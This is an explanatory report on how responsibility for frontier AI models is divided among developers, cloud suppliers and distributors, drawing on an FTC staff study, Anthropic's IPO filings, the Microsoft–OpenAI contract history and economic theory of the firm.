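# Who is responsible for a frontier AI model built through a cloud partnership

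## What are the separate jobs in a cloud partnership, and what does "responsible" mean?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Building one takes more computing power than most AI companies own, so several developers have signed long-term agreements with large cloud companies, which rent out computers over the internet. OpenAI has an agreement with Microsoft, and Anthropic has agreements with Amazon and Google. Under these agreements, one company designs the model and another supplies the machines. A customer may buy the model from either of them or from a third company that has built it into another product. If the model helps somebody commit a crime, it can be hard to tell which of these companies could or should have prevented it.

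Cloud companies invest in AI developers, and the developers pay them for computing. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) is a staff study of three partnerships by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. It lists publicly reported investments of $13.75 billion by Microsoft in OpenAI, $8 billion by Amazon in Anthropic and $2.55 billion by Google in Anthropic. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Anthropic had promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion in total, payable even for computers it leaves idle. Google's share is about $121 billion, Amazon's $110 billion and Microsoft's $45 billion.

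### From investment to product

The first job is funding. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and he expected the cost to reach $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Few investors can provide that much money, but the cloud companies can. Fortune (2026) names Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia among Anthropic's backers.

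Next, the developer gathers a very large amount of text and other material to train the model. For its Llama 3 model, Meta used more than 15 trillion tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word), which FTC staff equate to roughly 112 million novels. Specialised chips process the material in parallel and adjust the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, until the model predicts the material well. A further round of training, called fine-tuning, uses people's rankings of the model's answers to make it more likely to give the kind they prefer. The choice of chips can limit the choice of supplier, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft each design AI chips that they do not sell and only rent out through their own clouds.

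Training produces a file of weights, which consists of billions or trillions of numbers. Someone has to store and guard this file, because anyone with a copy can run or modify the model. Some developers publish their weights for free download, but none of the five companies in the FTC staff's study had done so with its flagship model when the staff wrote their report.

Hosting means running the finished model each time a user sends it a request, which engineers call inference. Like training, it needs specialised chips, but it continues for as long as anybody uses the model. The host's machines can record how many requests each account sent and, depending on the set-up, what was in them, so a fraud or cyberattack carried out with the model may show up there first.

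Customers of a closed model never receive the weights. Their software sends requests to the model and receives answers through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's program use another's. The developer may run its own API while a cloud company sells the same model on its platform, as Amazon sells Claude through its Bedrock service. Other companies then integrate the model into their own products or services. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to trace who supplies whom in the industry. One entry shows ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, getting access to OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud. Another shows IBM putting OpenAI's models inside the platform its consultants use to serve clients. People who use the final product or service may not know whose model is answering.

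### Three roles, often in one company

Apart from funding, most of the work in a cloud partnership falls to three roles. The developer designs and trains the model. The compute supplier provides the chips and data centres for training or running it. The distributor gives customers access to the model through its own platform or products. Each role is defined relative to a particular model, and one company can hold several. Amazon, for example, has invested in Anthropic and sells Claude through Bedrock, and FTC staff also list it as Anthropic's primary cloud provider and training partner. A cloud company with a long-term agreement of this sort is a cloud partner. It is often also a competitor, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop their own models.

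A developer can also have many partners. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's share prospectus with the filings of the companies that supply it, invest in it and host its capacity. It found eighteen ties, counting Google's shareholding and cloud contract separately. SpaceX is on the list, although it owns xAI, which develops the rival Grok models.

These combinations last. Cen and colleagues found documents linking Microsoft and OpenAI in all 48 months they covered. Documents mentioned investment in all 48 months and the supply of goods or services in 39. For Anthropic and Google, the total was 44 months. The counts come from press coverage and company announcements, which favor well-known companies. They are decent evidence that the same pairs kept several kinds of tie for years, but they don't show which company had more power.

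The alternative to a partnership is to do everything in one company. Google designs its own chips, runs them in its own cloud, trains Gemini and puts AI answers into its own search engine. Economists call such a company vertically integrated. SpaceX became similarly integrated through acquisitions. xAI bought the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, so a single group now owns computing infrastructure, a developer and a network that carries the developer's chatbot. Integration gives a regulator a single company to deal with, but it is rarely complete. Developers often hire outside contractors to label training data, and Google is integrated only for Gemini, while its role with Claude is that of a supplier and investor.

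### Four meanings of "responsible"

People who ask which company is responsible for a model can mean quite different things by it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, the concept overlaps with accountability, liability, blame, causation and the duties of a role. For cloud partnerships four meanings do most of the work:

- **Cause.** The company did something, or failed to do something, that contributed to the outcome.
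- **Control.** The company is able to prevent the outcome, stop it or change it.
- **Safety duty.** The law obliges the company to do something about the model's risks, such as testing it or reporting incidents.
- **Liability.** The company has to pay for the harm afterwards.

Moral blame usually requires both cause and control. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it makes no sense to blame someone for an accident they could not have avoided by acting differently. The law can assign responsibility more freely. A legislature can impose a safety duty on a company that has harmed nobody, and under strict liability a court can make a company pay without finding it at fault.

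An invented case shows how much the four can differ. Alder, a developer, trains a model. Basalt, a cloud company, runs the model in its data centres and holds the usage logs. Cobalt, a software company, sells the model under its own brand as an assistant for accounts departments. One of Cobalt's customers spends three weeks using the assistant to write fake invoices in the style of real suppliers, and a small building firm pays out $60,000 on them.

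The customer was the main cause of the loss, but all three companies contributed. Alder trained a model that will imitate a supplier's letter on request, and Cobalt sold access to it without checking who was buying. Basalt's machines did the computing, but they did the same for every honest customer, so Basalt's contribution was small.

Control, by contrast, is split among three companies. Only Basalt can notice the fraud, because only it has the logs, which show a single account producing thousands of near-identical invoices to different addresses. Cobalt can stop the fraud by closing the account, which takes a minute, if someone tells it to. Alder can fix the model by retraining it to refuse such requests, but that would take weeks and inconvenience honest bookkeepers who want a template.

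Suppose the local statute requires whoever trains a large model to test it before release. That safety duty falls on Alder, which ran the tests and complied. Basalt had the evidence of fraud on its disks but had no duty under the statute. When the building firm looks for someone to sue, it can find only Cobalt's name. If the firm wins, Cobalt pays damages for the fraud, even though only Basalt was in a position to notice it and only Alder could repair the model used to commit it.

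Small changes in the facts change which firm is responsible in which sense. If Basalt encrypts the logs and Cobalt holds the key, Cobalt becomes the one able to notice a problem. If Cobalt has fine-tuned the model on its own data, it is also part of the cause, and under some statutes it may have the duty to test. If the three were divisions of one company, that company would have had the logs, the off switch and the means of retraining, and it could not argue that another firm had them.

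### The problem of many hands

The difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people have contributed is older than AI. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called it the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute in so many ways to a decision that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. The usual responses are to blame whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. Thompson thought that both distort the idea of responsibility, so he asked whether each individual's conduct helped to cause the outcome and whether they acted of their own will. Each test has its own excuses, which Thompson wanted to examine rather than accept without scrutiny.

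Some of the advice in Thompson's later work, *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), applies well to companies. Thompson recommends describing the outcome narrowly. It may be impossible to name one person who caused an oil spill, but quite possible to name the people who skipped the usual safety precautions in drilling the well. Similarly, it is hard to say who caused the invoice fraud, but easy to say that Basalt left three weeks of logs unread. Thompson also argues that executives cannot plead ignorance of a particular lapse if lapses of that kind are common enough that any competent person would expect them. It would therefore be a weak excuse for Basalt to say it had never heard of this customer. Basalt could still argue that it had no duty to read the logs because nobody had given it that job.

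*An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) rejects as too quick the conclusion that responsibility is impossible to assign in principle when many hands are involved, and traces that conclusion mainly to faulty method. The invented case supports this view, although each company's contribution is easy to list there because the case is invented. In a real dispute, three companies would hold the test results, logs and customer records, and each would have commercial and legal reasons not to share what it held. For cloud partnerships, then, the practical problem is mostly missing information.

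In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing, as one of four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) restates the other three: developers dismiss errors as unavoidable bugs, people blame the computer as if it were a moral actor, and companies own software without being liable for it. Software vendors of the time claimed full property rights in their programs, while their licences disclaimed responsibility for whatever the programs did. Many people contributed to these programs, since teams wrote them using components from elsewhere, but a vendor had usually put the parts together and sold the result.

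That vendor is harder to find in the arrangements described in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023). The paper looks at the problem across a chain of companies rather than among people inside one organisation. Each company keeps running its own component and offers it to the others as a service. Typically no company controls the whole chain, and each has an "accountability horizon" beyond which it cannot see. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom they deal with in turn. The developer knows how it trained the model but little about how distant customers use it, while those customers know their own uses but little about the training. A proper risk assessment needs both kinds of knowledge, so the paper argues that in many cases nobody can carry one out.

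Cobbe and colleagues add that service providers structure their services to keep control and avoid liability. A provider can change or withdraw the service whenever it likes, while its contract disclaims liability for what happens through the customer's use. European data protection law can make this worse because it puts the main duties on the "controller", which is supposed to be in charge of the processing, and lighter ones on the "processor", which follows instructions. The customer of an AI service will probably count as the controller and the provider as the processor, even if the customer is a small company that signed a contract it could not negotiate and cannot inspect the model. The EU's highest court has held that the facts outweigh such labels, but someone has to bring a case or open an investigation first.

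This argument fits frontier partnerships only in part. It rests on legal and conceptual analysis, and its typical chain has a large provider at one end, thousands of small customers at the other, and companies in between that may never have heard of each other. Microsoft and OpenAI have negotiated with each other for years, so each should be able to see much further along the chain, at least as far as the other partner. They can see less downstream, where distributors sell to businesses that sell to other businesses. Outsiders also have a limited view. Cape Fear Advisors counted eighteen ties, of which only four were named in both sides' filings. Anthropic's prospectus does not name Akamai, a hosting company to which Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion. Akamai's filings do name Anthropic, so a court or a victim can find the tie, but not from Anthropic's prospectus alone.

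More disclosure would help with some of this ignorance. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) attributes part of it to commercial confidentiality, which a legislature could override. But the paper also points out that a company may be unaware that it has created a risk, and that some risks arise only when one company's component is combined with another's, so there is nothing to disclose until the product is in use.

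There is less agreement on what to do about it. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work, observes that most proposed rules assume some entity has power over the system and can answer for it. Cobbe and colleagues would first establish who does what for whom, then leave out companies whose supporting services do not meaningfully affect the outcome. That might or might not excuse a host like Basalt. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility by each company's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. In the invented example, this would give Basalt a share of the responsibility because of the logs.

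Thompson proposes naming an overseer in advance, so that everyone knows who is responsible if oversight fails. Thompson admits that this involves more people, though with more exact duties. The contract between a developer and its cloud partner is the obvious place to name an overseer.

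## What do the partnership contracts give each company?

If a developer and its cloud partner have agreed who oversees what, the agreement will be in their contracts, most of which they keep secret. The best general record of these contracts is a report by FTC staff. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to answer questions about their partnerships, and the report draws on what they had supplied by September 2024. To protect trade secrets, FTC staff blacked out parts of the report and often wrote that "at least one" partnership had a certain term, without naming it. The report is therefore good evidence of what kinds of rights these deals contained, but weaker evidence of who held them. OpenAI and Anthropic have also both renegotiated their deals since September 2024.

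### Money, votes and advice

An ordinary share gives its holder a claim on profits and a vote. Amazon and Google held nonvoting shares in Anthropic, according to press reports cited by FTC staff. Microsoft had a claim on OpenAI's profits, reportedly capped at $92 billion, but the staff knew of no public statement of what kind of ownership gave it that claim.

The cloud companies could also receive a share of sales. Press reports described revenue sharing in all three partnerships, and the companies' internal documents confirmed it for more than one. The sharing reportedly extended to the developer's own API, so a cloud company could earn money from customers who did not use its platform. Some of the companies recognised in internal documents that the cloud partner might one day buy the developer, while others were less receptive to the idea.

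The cloud companies had milder forms of influence over developers' decisions. Microsoft had an observer's seat on OpenAI's board, which let it attend without voting, until it gave up the seat in July 2024. A spokesperson said at the time that Microsoft would still receive information from OpenAI. Before that, Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, had sat on the boards of both companies for more than three years. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one entitled the cloud company to advance notice of important decisions. FTC staff thought such rights could give the cloud companies influence, but found that the companies used them to very different extents. Advance notice gives a partner time to object, but the developer can still go ahead.

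### Exclusivity and parity

Under an exclusivity clause, the developer may use, or sell through, only one cloud. A parity clause lets the developer deal with other clouds, but requires it to treat its partner as well as it treats them, or as well as it treats itself.

One cloud company's internal list shows that it had asked to get new models at the same time as the developer's own customers, with the same features, support, prices and promotion, and equal pay for its sales staff. In at least one partnership, the contract effectively required the developer to offer models on its partner's cloud that matched those on its own API, so it could not release a new model by itself first or keep a substantially better one for its direct customers.

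A term like that is mainly about sales, but it also affects safety. A cautious developer might want to offer a new model to its own customers for a month, so it can watch them closely before thousands of businesses get the model through a cloud platform. Under strict parity, it would need its partner's agreement.

### Computing in return for investment

At the time of the study, press reports described OpenAI's spending commitment to Microsoft only as "billions". Anthropic had committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon, not counting any commitment made after Amazon's latest investment, and at least $3 billion with Google, more than Google had invested in Anthropic by then.

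Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in a developer, which spends all of it on that company's cloud. The money comes back as revenue, and the cloud company keeps its shares. FTC staff call this circular spending. The cloud company's real cost is the machines, buildings and electricity. One cloud company noted internally that it could resell the capacity or use it itself if the developer ran out of money, so even this cost is not wholly at risk. Internal documents suggest that several companies saw the investment and the cloud contract as linked, and one put the cloud commitment first in its list of reasons for the partnership. One company had nevertheless said publicly that separate teams handled the two.

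The developers got scarce computers, some at discounts well above those the cloud companies advertised. Other large customers also negotiate private discounts, so the staff could not tell how unusual these were. Microsoft built a supercomputer for OpenAI's exclusive use and in 2020 ranked it among the five largest publicly disclosed. Developers also helped design their partners' chips. Anthropic, for instance, works with Amazon on the Trainium chips. At least one cloud company saw its partnership as a way to keep a leading developer from training only on a competitor's chips. These arrangements make it harder for a developer to leave, because it has to get out of its spending commitments and adapt its software to different hardware.

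### Access to models and confidential information

According to FTC staff, several partnerships gave the cloud companies not only a finished product to sell but also access to core technology such as the models, the training methods and the source code. In some cases they also had the right to test that technology or build a business on it. One cloud company described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models became competitive. Executives at one company agreed that it made no sense to pay for the same research twice.

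At least one partnership provided for engineers from one company to work at the other, and one respondent called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical information. At least one cloud company could see the output of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on that output.

Cloud companies also received commercial information from developers. One could see how many customers used its partner's API and how the partner's revenue changed each week, and at least one contract required the developer to share such figures. Developers have to forecast their computing needs years ahead, and one cloud company valued these forecasts as a "crystal ball" for planning its chips and data centres. In return, developers received technical support, and at least one sought, or planned to seek, training data from its partner's products.

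By 2024 a cloud partner could know a good deal about how its developer built a model, who bought it and how fast sales were growing. This weakens any claim that the partner only rented out computers and had no idea what the developer was doing with them. But the staff were studying competition, and the information they list is about technology and revenue, so a company could have all of it without knowing which users were committing fraud.

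### Microsoft and OpenAI since 2019

Microsoft's contract with OpenAI is the oldest of these and has changed the most. It began in 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Microsoft invested again in 2021 but did not announce the amount at the time. When the two companies extended the partnership in January 2023, Microsoft confirmed that its cloud, Azure, would run all of OpenAI's research, products and API. Later that year Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation".

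Microsoft had exclusivity over both OpenAI's purchases of computing and its sales through clouds, and it gave up exclusivity over purchases first. In January 2025, Microsoft announced that OpenAI could buy new capacity elsewhere, provided OpenAI offered Microsoft the business first (a right of first refusal). OpenAI's API remained exclusive to Azure.

In October 2025 OpenAI completed a recapitalisation, which restructured its ownership. Its commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and issued ordinary shares. Microsoft exchanged its capped claim on profits for about 27% of the company, worth roughly $135 billion. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal.

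According to the same announcement, Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032, even if OpenAI built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most work as well as people can. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end sooner, in 2030 or when an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft said that weights, model architecture and the code for running and fine-tuning models did not count as research methods, and that it kept its rights to them. The right to use the weights may be the most important detail in the agreement for safety, because a company with that right can do much more with a model than one that may only resell access to it.

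On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an amendment that lets it sell all its products through any cloud. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, but the total is now capped and the payments no longer depend on OpenAI's technological progress. Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a revenue share. Microsoft remains a major shareholder and OpenAI's "primary cloud partner".

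Microsoft also keeps priority, with OpenAI's products shipping first on Azure unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what they need. Read literally, Microsoft loses that priority only if it is both unable and unwilling, so if it were willing but unable, it might be able to delay a launch elsewhere. This wording comes from the announcement, and the contract itself may well be clearer.

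Three months later, on 28 July, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported that the companies had revised their partnership "again". It lists a non-exclusive licence through 2032, sales on any cloud, first release on Azure, an end to Microsoft's payments and a capped revenue share through 2030. All its terms are in the April announcement, so the article is almost certainly a late account of the April amendment. However, it says that OpenAI's products ship first on Azure unless Microsoft "cannot or chooses not to" support them, which would let Microsoft decline even if it could support them.

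OpenAI had begun buying computing from other suppliers before then. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI would buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years, and in November 2025 OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion agreement with Amazon. Those deals made Microsoft easier to replace as a supplier but did not affect Microsoft's licence, which would survive even if OpenAI moved all its computing to another cloud.

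### Anthropic and its three clouds

Anthropic never had a single cloud partner with Microsoft's position. Its stock market listing in November 2026 made many of its terms public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States, describes an unusual set of share classes. Business partners mainly hold Class N shares, which have no vote except where the law requires one. If a partner such as Amazon sells its Class N shares to an unconnected buyer, they generally turn into ordinary voting shares.

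Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects a majority of the directors. On other shareholder matters, a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes through a single special share.

*Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4% at the listing, all in Class N shares. Amazon had invested about $18 billion. Google had invested about $23 billion before the listing and added about $10 billion in a private sale alongside it, in which Microsoft and several chip companies also bought shares. Amazon also holds convertible notes, a form of debt it can exchange for shares, but only while its stake is no more than 12%. It could have waived this limit for the listing but chose not to. Converting all the notes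 would have raised its stake to 23.6%.

Amazon bought $8 billion of Anthropic's convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, then two lots of non-voting shares for $5 billion each in the second quarter of 2026. It has a further $15 billion available for Anthropic under a financing agreement. These figures come from Amazon's own accounts, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026).

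The remaining money comes with conditions. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, under contracts filed with Anthropic's prospectus, Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, while Amazon's funding depends on amounts of computing capacity. Anthropic blacked out the targets and the amounts, along with the price of the chips and some of the prices at which notes convert into shares. The rules allow this for information that a company treats as confidential and not material to investors, but it prevents outsiders from judging how hard the targets are to meet. That difficulty matters because a developer just short of its revenue target, with billions of dollars of funding at stake, has a strong reason to release a model on time rather than delay it for more testing.

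Chip suppliers have started lending in a similar way. Broadcom, which designs chips, agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic instead of rent on leased chips. The notes carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt rather than collecting. Rijo reports that Anthropic receives none of this money in cash.

Anthropic's commitments to buy computing have grown even faster than the investments in the company. It has now promised Amazon and Google many times the sums reported in the FTC study. The Amazon commitment runs until April 2036 and averages about $11 billion a year, while the Google commitment runs until July 2033 and averages more than $16 billion a year.

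Microsoft joined later, in November 2025, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a guide for investors. It pledged to invest up to $5 billion, and Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of Azure services. A year later the minimum purchase was $44.9 billion. Sean points out that Anthropic pays only as the cloud companies deliver the capacity, so a supplier that falls behind on construction gets paid later.

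### Who depends on whom

The developer is more obviously dependent on the cloud provider than the reverse. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, adds up at least $475 billion of cloud commitments across all of Anthropic's suppliers, and as much as $750 billion with leased chips included. By contrast, many of Anthropic's own customers can cut their spending or leave with little or no notice. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, which together equal about three-quarters of its revenue for those months. Most of the spending goes into future models, so a supplier that withheld capacity could slow Anthropic's next model even if existing customers noticed nothing.

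Anthropic also relies on the cloud providers to sell Claude. Their marketplaces, where a business can add Claude to its existing cloud bill, brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and 44% in the first nine months of 2026. EconoTimes gives 48% for the first half of 2026, so the share must have fallen in the third quarter, but one quarter is too short to show that Anthropic is becoming less dependent on the providers.

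The clouds charge for this service. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, an article by 龙 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, cites a Reuters estimate that Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar of these sales in 2025, or $351 million. The fees then seem to have jumped. Lichtenberg cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's payments to such partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, which would be more than a third of its marketplace sales in that period. Either the clouds now take a much bigger cut, or the two figures measure different things.

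The distributors often collect customers' payments too. 龙 reports that customers owed Anthropic $909 million at the end of 2025, and that Amazon and Google were collecting 60% of it on Anthropic's behalf. A dispute with either company could delay Anthropic's receipt of the money even if customers had paid on time.

According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the cloud companies may put their own computing needs first, or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". Microsoft, which supplies Anthropic and owns a large part of OpenAI, fits that description. Anthropic also tells investors that the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms on their platforms and may learn things that help their competing products. Because a prospectus has to list everything that might go wrong, these warnings are evidence of what the contracts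 make possible but do not show that any cloud company has done it.

The cloud companies have come to depend on the developers as well. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports from Microsoft's quarterly filing that OpenAI brought the company $10 billion in the three months to September 2026, about 11% of its revenue. This was more than Microsoft earned from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences for PCs and its Surface devices. Amazon reported gains of $62.9 billion on private investments in the first nine months of 2026, mostly from the rising value of its Anthropic stock. A serious accident with Claude could wipe out a good part of these paper gains. Amazon therefore has a financial reason to care about Anthropic's safety even where it has no duty to, but it also has a financial reason to want fast growth.

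Neither side can easily leave the partnership, but a split would probably hurt the developer more. Microsoft would lose OpenAI's $10 billion a quarter, but it would keep the other 89% of its revenue and many data centres that other customers want. A developer that lost its main supplier might have nowhere to train its models. Both developers now have several suppliers, which reduces this risk, but computing capacity is scarce and another cloud may not have enough to spare at short notice.

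None of the terms described here lets a cloud company order a developer to delay or withdraw a model, although the blacked-out passages could contain such a right. Without such a right, a cloud company would have to use its leverage over computing, funding or sales. Microsoft's position with OpenAI's models is different because its licence also gives it rights over the technology itself.

### Who holds which right

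The table lists what each cloud company holds. "Undisclosed" marks terms that FTC staff withheld or did not tie to a named partnership, and terms that the companies left out of their announcements and filings. The FTC study did not cover Microsoft's partnership with Anthropic, which began later.

| Right | Microsoft in OpenAI | Amazon in Anthropic | Google in Anthropic | Microsoft in Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
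| Shares | About 27% (October 2025) | 14.6%, non-voting, plus convertible notes | 13.4%, non-voting | Up to $5 billion pledged in 2025, plus shares bought at the listing |
| Revenue | Share of OpenAI's revenue through 2030; percentage and cap undisclosed | Fee on marketplace sales; contract rate undisclosed | Fee on marketplace sales; contract rate undisclosed | Fee on marketplace sales; contract rate undisclosed |
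| Board and consultation | Gave up observer seat in 2024; consultation rights undisclosed | No vote; consultation rights undisclosed | No vote; consultation rights undisclosed | Outside the FTC study |
| Exclusivity | Products ship first on Azure; otherwise none since April 2026 | Claude also sells on other clouds; parity terms undisclosed | Claude also sells on other clouds; parity terms undisclosed | Claude also sells on other clouds; outside the FTC study |
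| Compute commitment | $250 billion added in October 2025 | At least $110 billion through April 2036 | At least $121.3 billion through July 2033 | At least $44.9 billion |
| Use of the model | Non-exclusive licence through 2032 | Sells Claude; wider access undisclosed | Sells Claude; wider access undisclosed | Sells Claude and uses it in Copilot; outside the FTC study |
| Confidential information | Receives information from OpenAI; details undisclosed | Sees prices and terms on its own platform; the rest undisclosed | Sees prices and terms on its own platform; the rest undisclosed | Sees prices and terms on its own platform; outside the FTC study |

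## Where does the theory of the firm place control?

Anthropic's commitment to Amazon runs until April 2036, and nobody can foresee everything the two companies will have to decide before then. They may disagree about who pays to move a half-trained model off a faulty type of chip, or who waits when a shipment of machines is late. Economists study this kind of problem in the theory of the firm, a field that began in the 1930s with the question of why companies exist. Much of it now deals with who gets to decide what a contract leaves open.

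### Why companies exist

Economists in the 1930s usually described the economy as coordinated by prices. If one employer pays more than another, workers move there until the difference disappears. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) pointed out that inside a company, workers change departments because a manager orders them to. He asked why anyone would set up an organisation that runs on orders if prices could coordinate the work.

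Coase argued that firms exist because using the market costs money. A buyer has to find out the prices and negotiate a separate contract for each purchase. An employer needs only one contract with a worker, who agrees to follow instructions within certain limits.

Long supply contracts can work similarly. The further ahead a buyer looks, the less it knows about what it will want, so the contract describes the service in general terms and the buyer fills in the details later. The choice among several jobs may not matter to the supplier, but it matters a lot to the buyer. Coase thought that a buyer who directs a supplier this way may have created something like a firm, and that there is no hard line between firms and markets.

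Renting a few computers by the hour is clearly a market purchase. A ten-year commitment is much closer to Coase's long contract, because the parties can fix a sum of money but not the details of chips that nobody has designed yet. But the cloud company cares a great deal about how the developer fills in those details, so the developer can't simply give the orders as the buyer. The cloud company would like the developer to use the cloud company's chips, and it has other customers for the same data centres.

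### Hold-up

In the 1970s Oliver Williamson, and separately Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian, identified a problem that, unlike haggling alone, could make one company want to buy another. According to the summary in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986), the problem arises when a buyer or seller has to make an investment that is worth less outside the relationship than inside it. Economists call this asset specificity.

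A developer can choose among suppliers until it adapts its training software to one supplier's chips, after which it would lose much of that work by leaving. The supplier can then hold out for better terms. A developer that foresees this hold-up problem may decide not to adapt its software, even if doing so would have benefited both companies.

*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) illustrates this with a yacht. A chef can spend 100 learning to cook a cuisine that is worth 240 to a rich passenger. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs the agreement of both the skipper and the passenger, and an equal split gives each of the three 80. The chef would lose 20, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the passenger owns the yacht, the passenger can replace the skipper, so only the chef and the passenger have to agree. Each gets 120, so the chef learns the cuisine.

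Williamson and Klein's group saw common ownership as a remedy. If the cloud company bought the developer, it could give orders instead of bargaining. Grossman and Hart objected that the developer's former owner would now be an employee but just as self-interested as before, and that the earlier theories did not explain why the employee would behave any better. Those theories also could not explain why one enormous company doesn't own everything.

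### Who owns the right to decide

Grossman and Hart divide contractual rights into specific rights, which the contract spells out, and residual control rights, which cover everything else and belong to whoever owns the asset. Suppose a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer, and the book sells so well that the publisher wants another print run. If the contract doesn't cover this, the printer decides whether to print more, because it owns the press. The publisher can probably still get the copies, but it will pay more for them than if it owned the press.

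Buying a company means buying the right to decide whatever its contracts leave open. This encourages the buyer to invest, because nobody else can use those decisions to demand better terms afterward. It discourages investment by the people who gave up that right, because the new owner can interfere in their work and keep more of the proceeds. The owner can't credibly promise to interfere only when it would help, since nobody can list in advance the decisions the promise would cover. Grossman and Hart conclude that control should go to the side whose investment matters much more. If both investments matter, the companies may do better by staying separate.

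Grossman and Hart tested the idea on American insurance, where either the insurer or the sales agent may own the list of clients. Agents who own their lists can take their clients to another insurer. The theory predicts that agents will own the lists where renewals depend on the agents' effort, such as when a car owner decides whether to renew after a claim. Agents who owned their lists brought in about 65% of premiums for property and casualty insurance, but only about 12% for life insurance, where customers seldom switch. This fits the theory, although a comparison of two broad categories is weak evidence. A similar question in cloud marketplaces is who should own the relationship with a business that buys Claude through Amazon. Under the theory, that depends on whether the customer stays because of the model or because of Amazon's service.

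A cloud partnership has at least two important assets, the machines and the weights, and they usually have different owners. If a developer needs thousands of extra chips for a month and has no contractual right to them, the cloud company decides whether to provide them. If a customer asks for a version of the model that refuses fewer requests, the developer decides whether to allow it, unless it has licensed its partner to make such changes. A broad licence like Microsoft's to OpenAI's models can therefore shift a good deal of control without changing who owns the weights.

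Hart and Moore define ownership more narrowly, as the right to keep other people from using an asset. This can give an owner some power over people it doesn't employ. AI researchers need computers, so a company that could shut them out has some influence over what they do. But Grossman and Hart give the example of a client who buys a law firm with a single lawyer. The client may be no better able than before to get a special service from that lawyer. A cloud company that bought a developer could likewise end up owning the weights but lose the researchers.

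Hart and Moore also conclude that two assets that are useless apart, like a lock and its key, should have one owner. A model's weights are useless without chips, but they don't usually need one particular data centre. This argument for a merger is therefore weak unless the software runs only on one company's hardware.

Finally, Hart and Moore distinguish control from a claim on profits. One company can buy a share of another's profits by contract, and needs ownership only if it wants to make decisions. Amazon and Google's non-voting shares in Anthropic fit this distinction well. But Hart and Moore assume that nobody is short of money, which is a large gap in their model because developers need billions of dollars from their partners. An investor with that much to offer may be able to demand rights that would belong to somebody else under the theory.

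### Why partners divide the rights

A worked example shows how these rights affect what each company does. It uses arbitrary units and the bargaining rule from Grossman and Hart's model. Each company gets its outside option, which is what it would have if the deal broke down, and the two split the remaining gain equally.

A developer can spend 40 on adapting its training to its partner's chips, which adds 60 to the partnership's joint value, for a net gain of 20. But if the developer can't use any of that work elsewhere, its outside option doesn't change and it receives half of the 60, or 30. It would lose 10, so it doesn't do the work.

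Now suppose the developer owns the new software and much of it also works on other clouds, so the investment raises the developer's outside option by 30. The developer gets that 30 plus half of the remaining 30, for a total of 45, so it invests. Being able to leave its partner gets it a better price, even if it never leaves.

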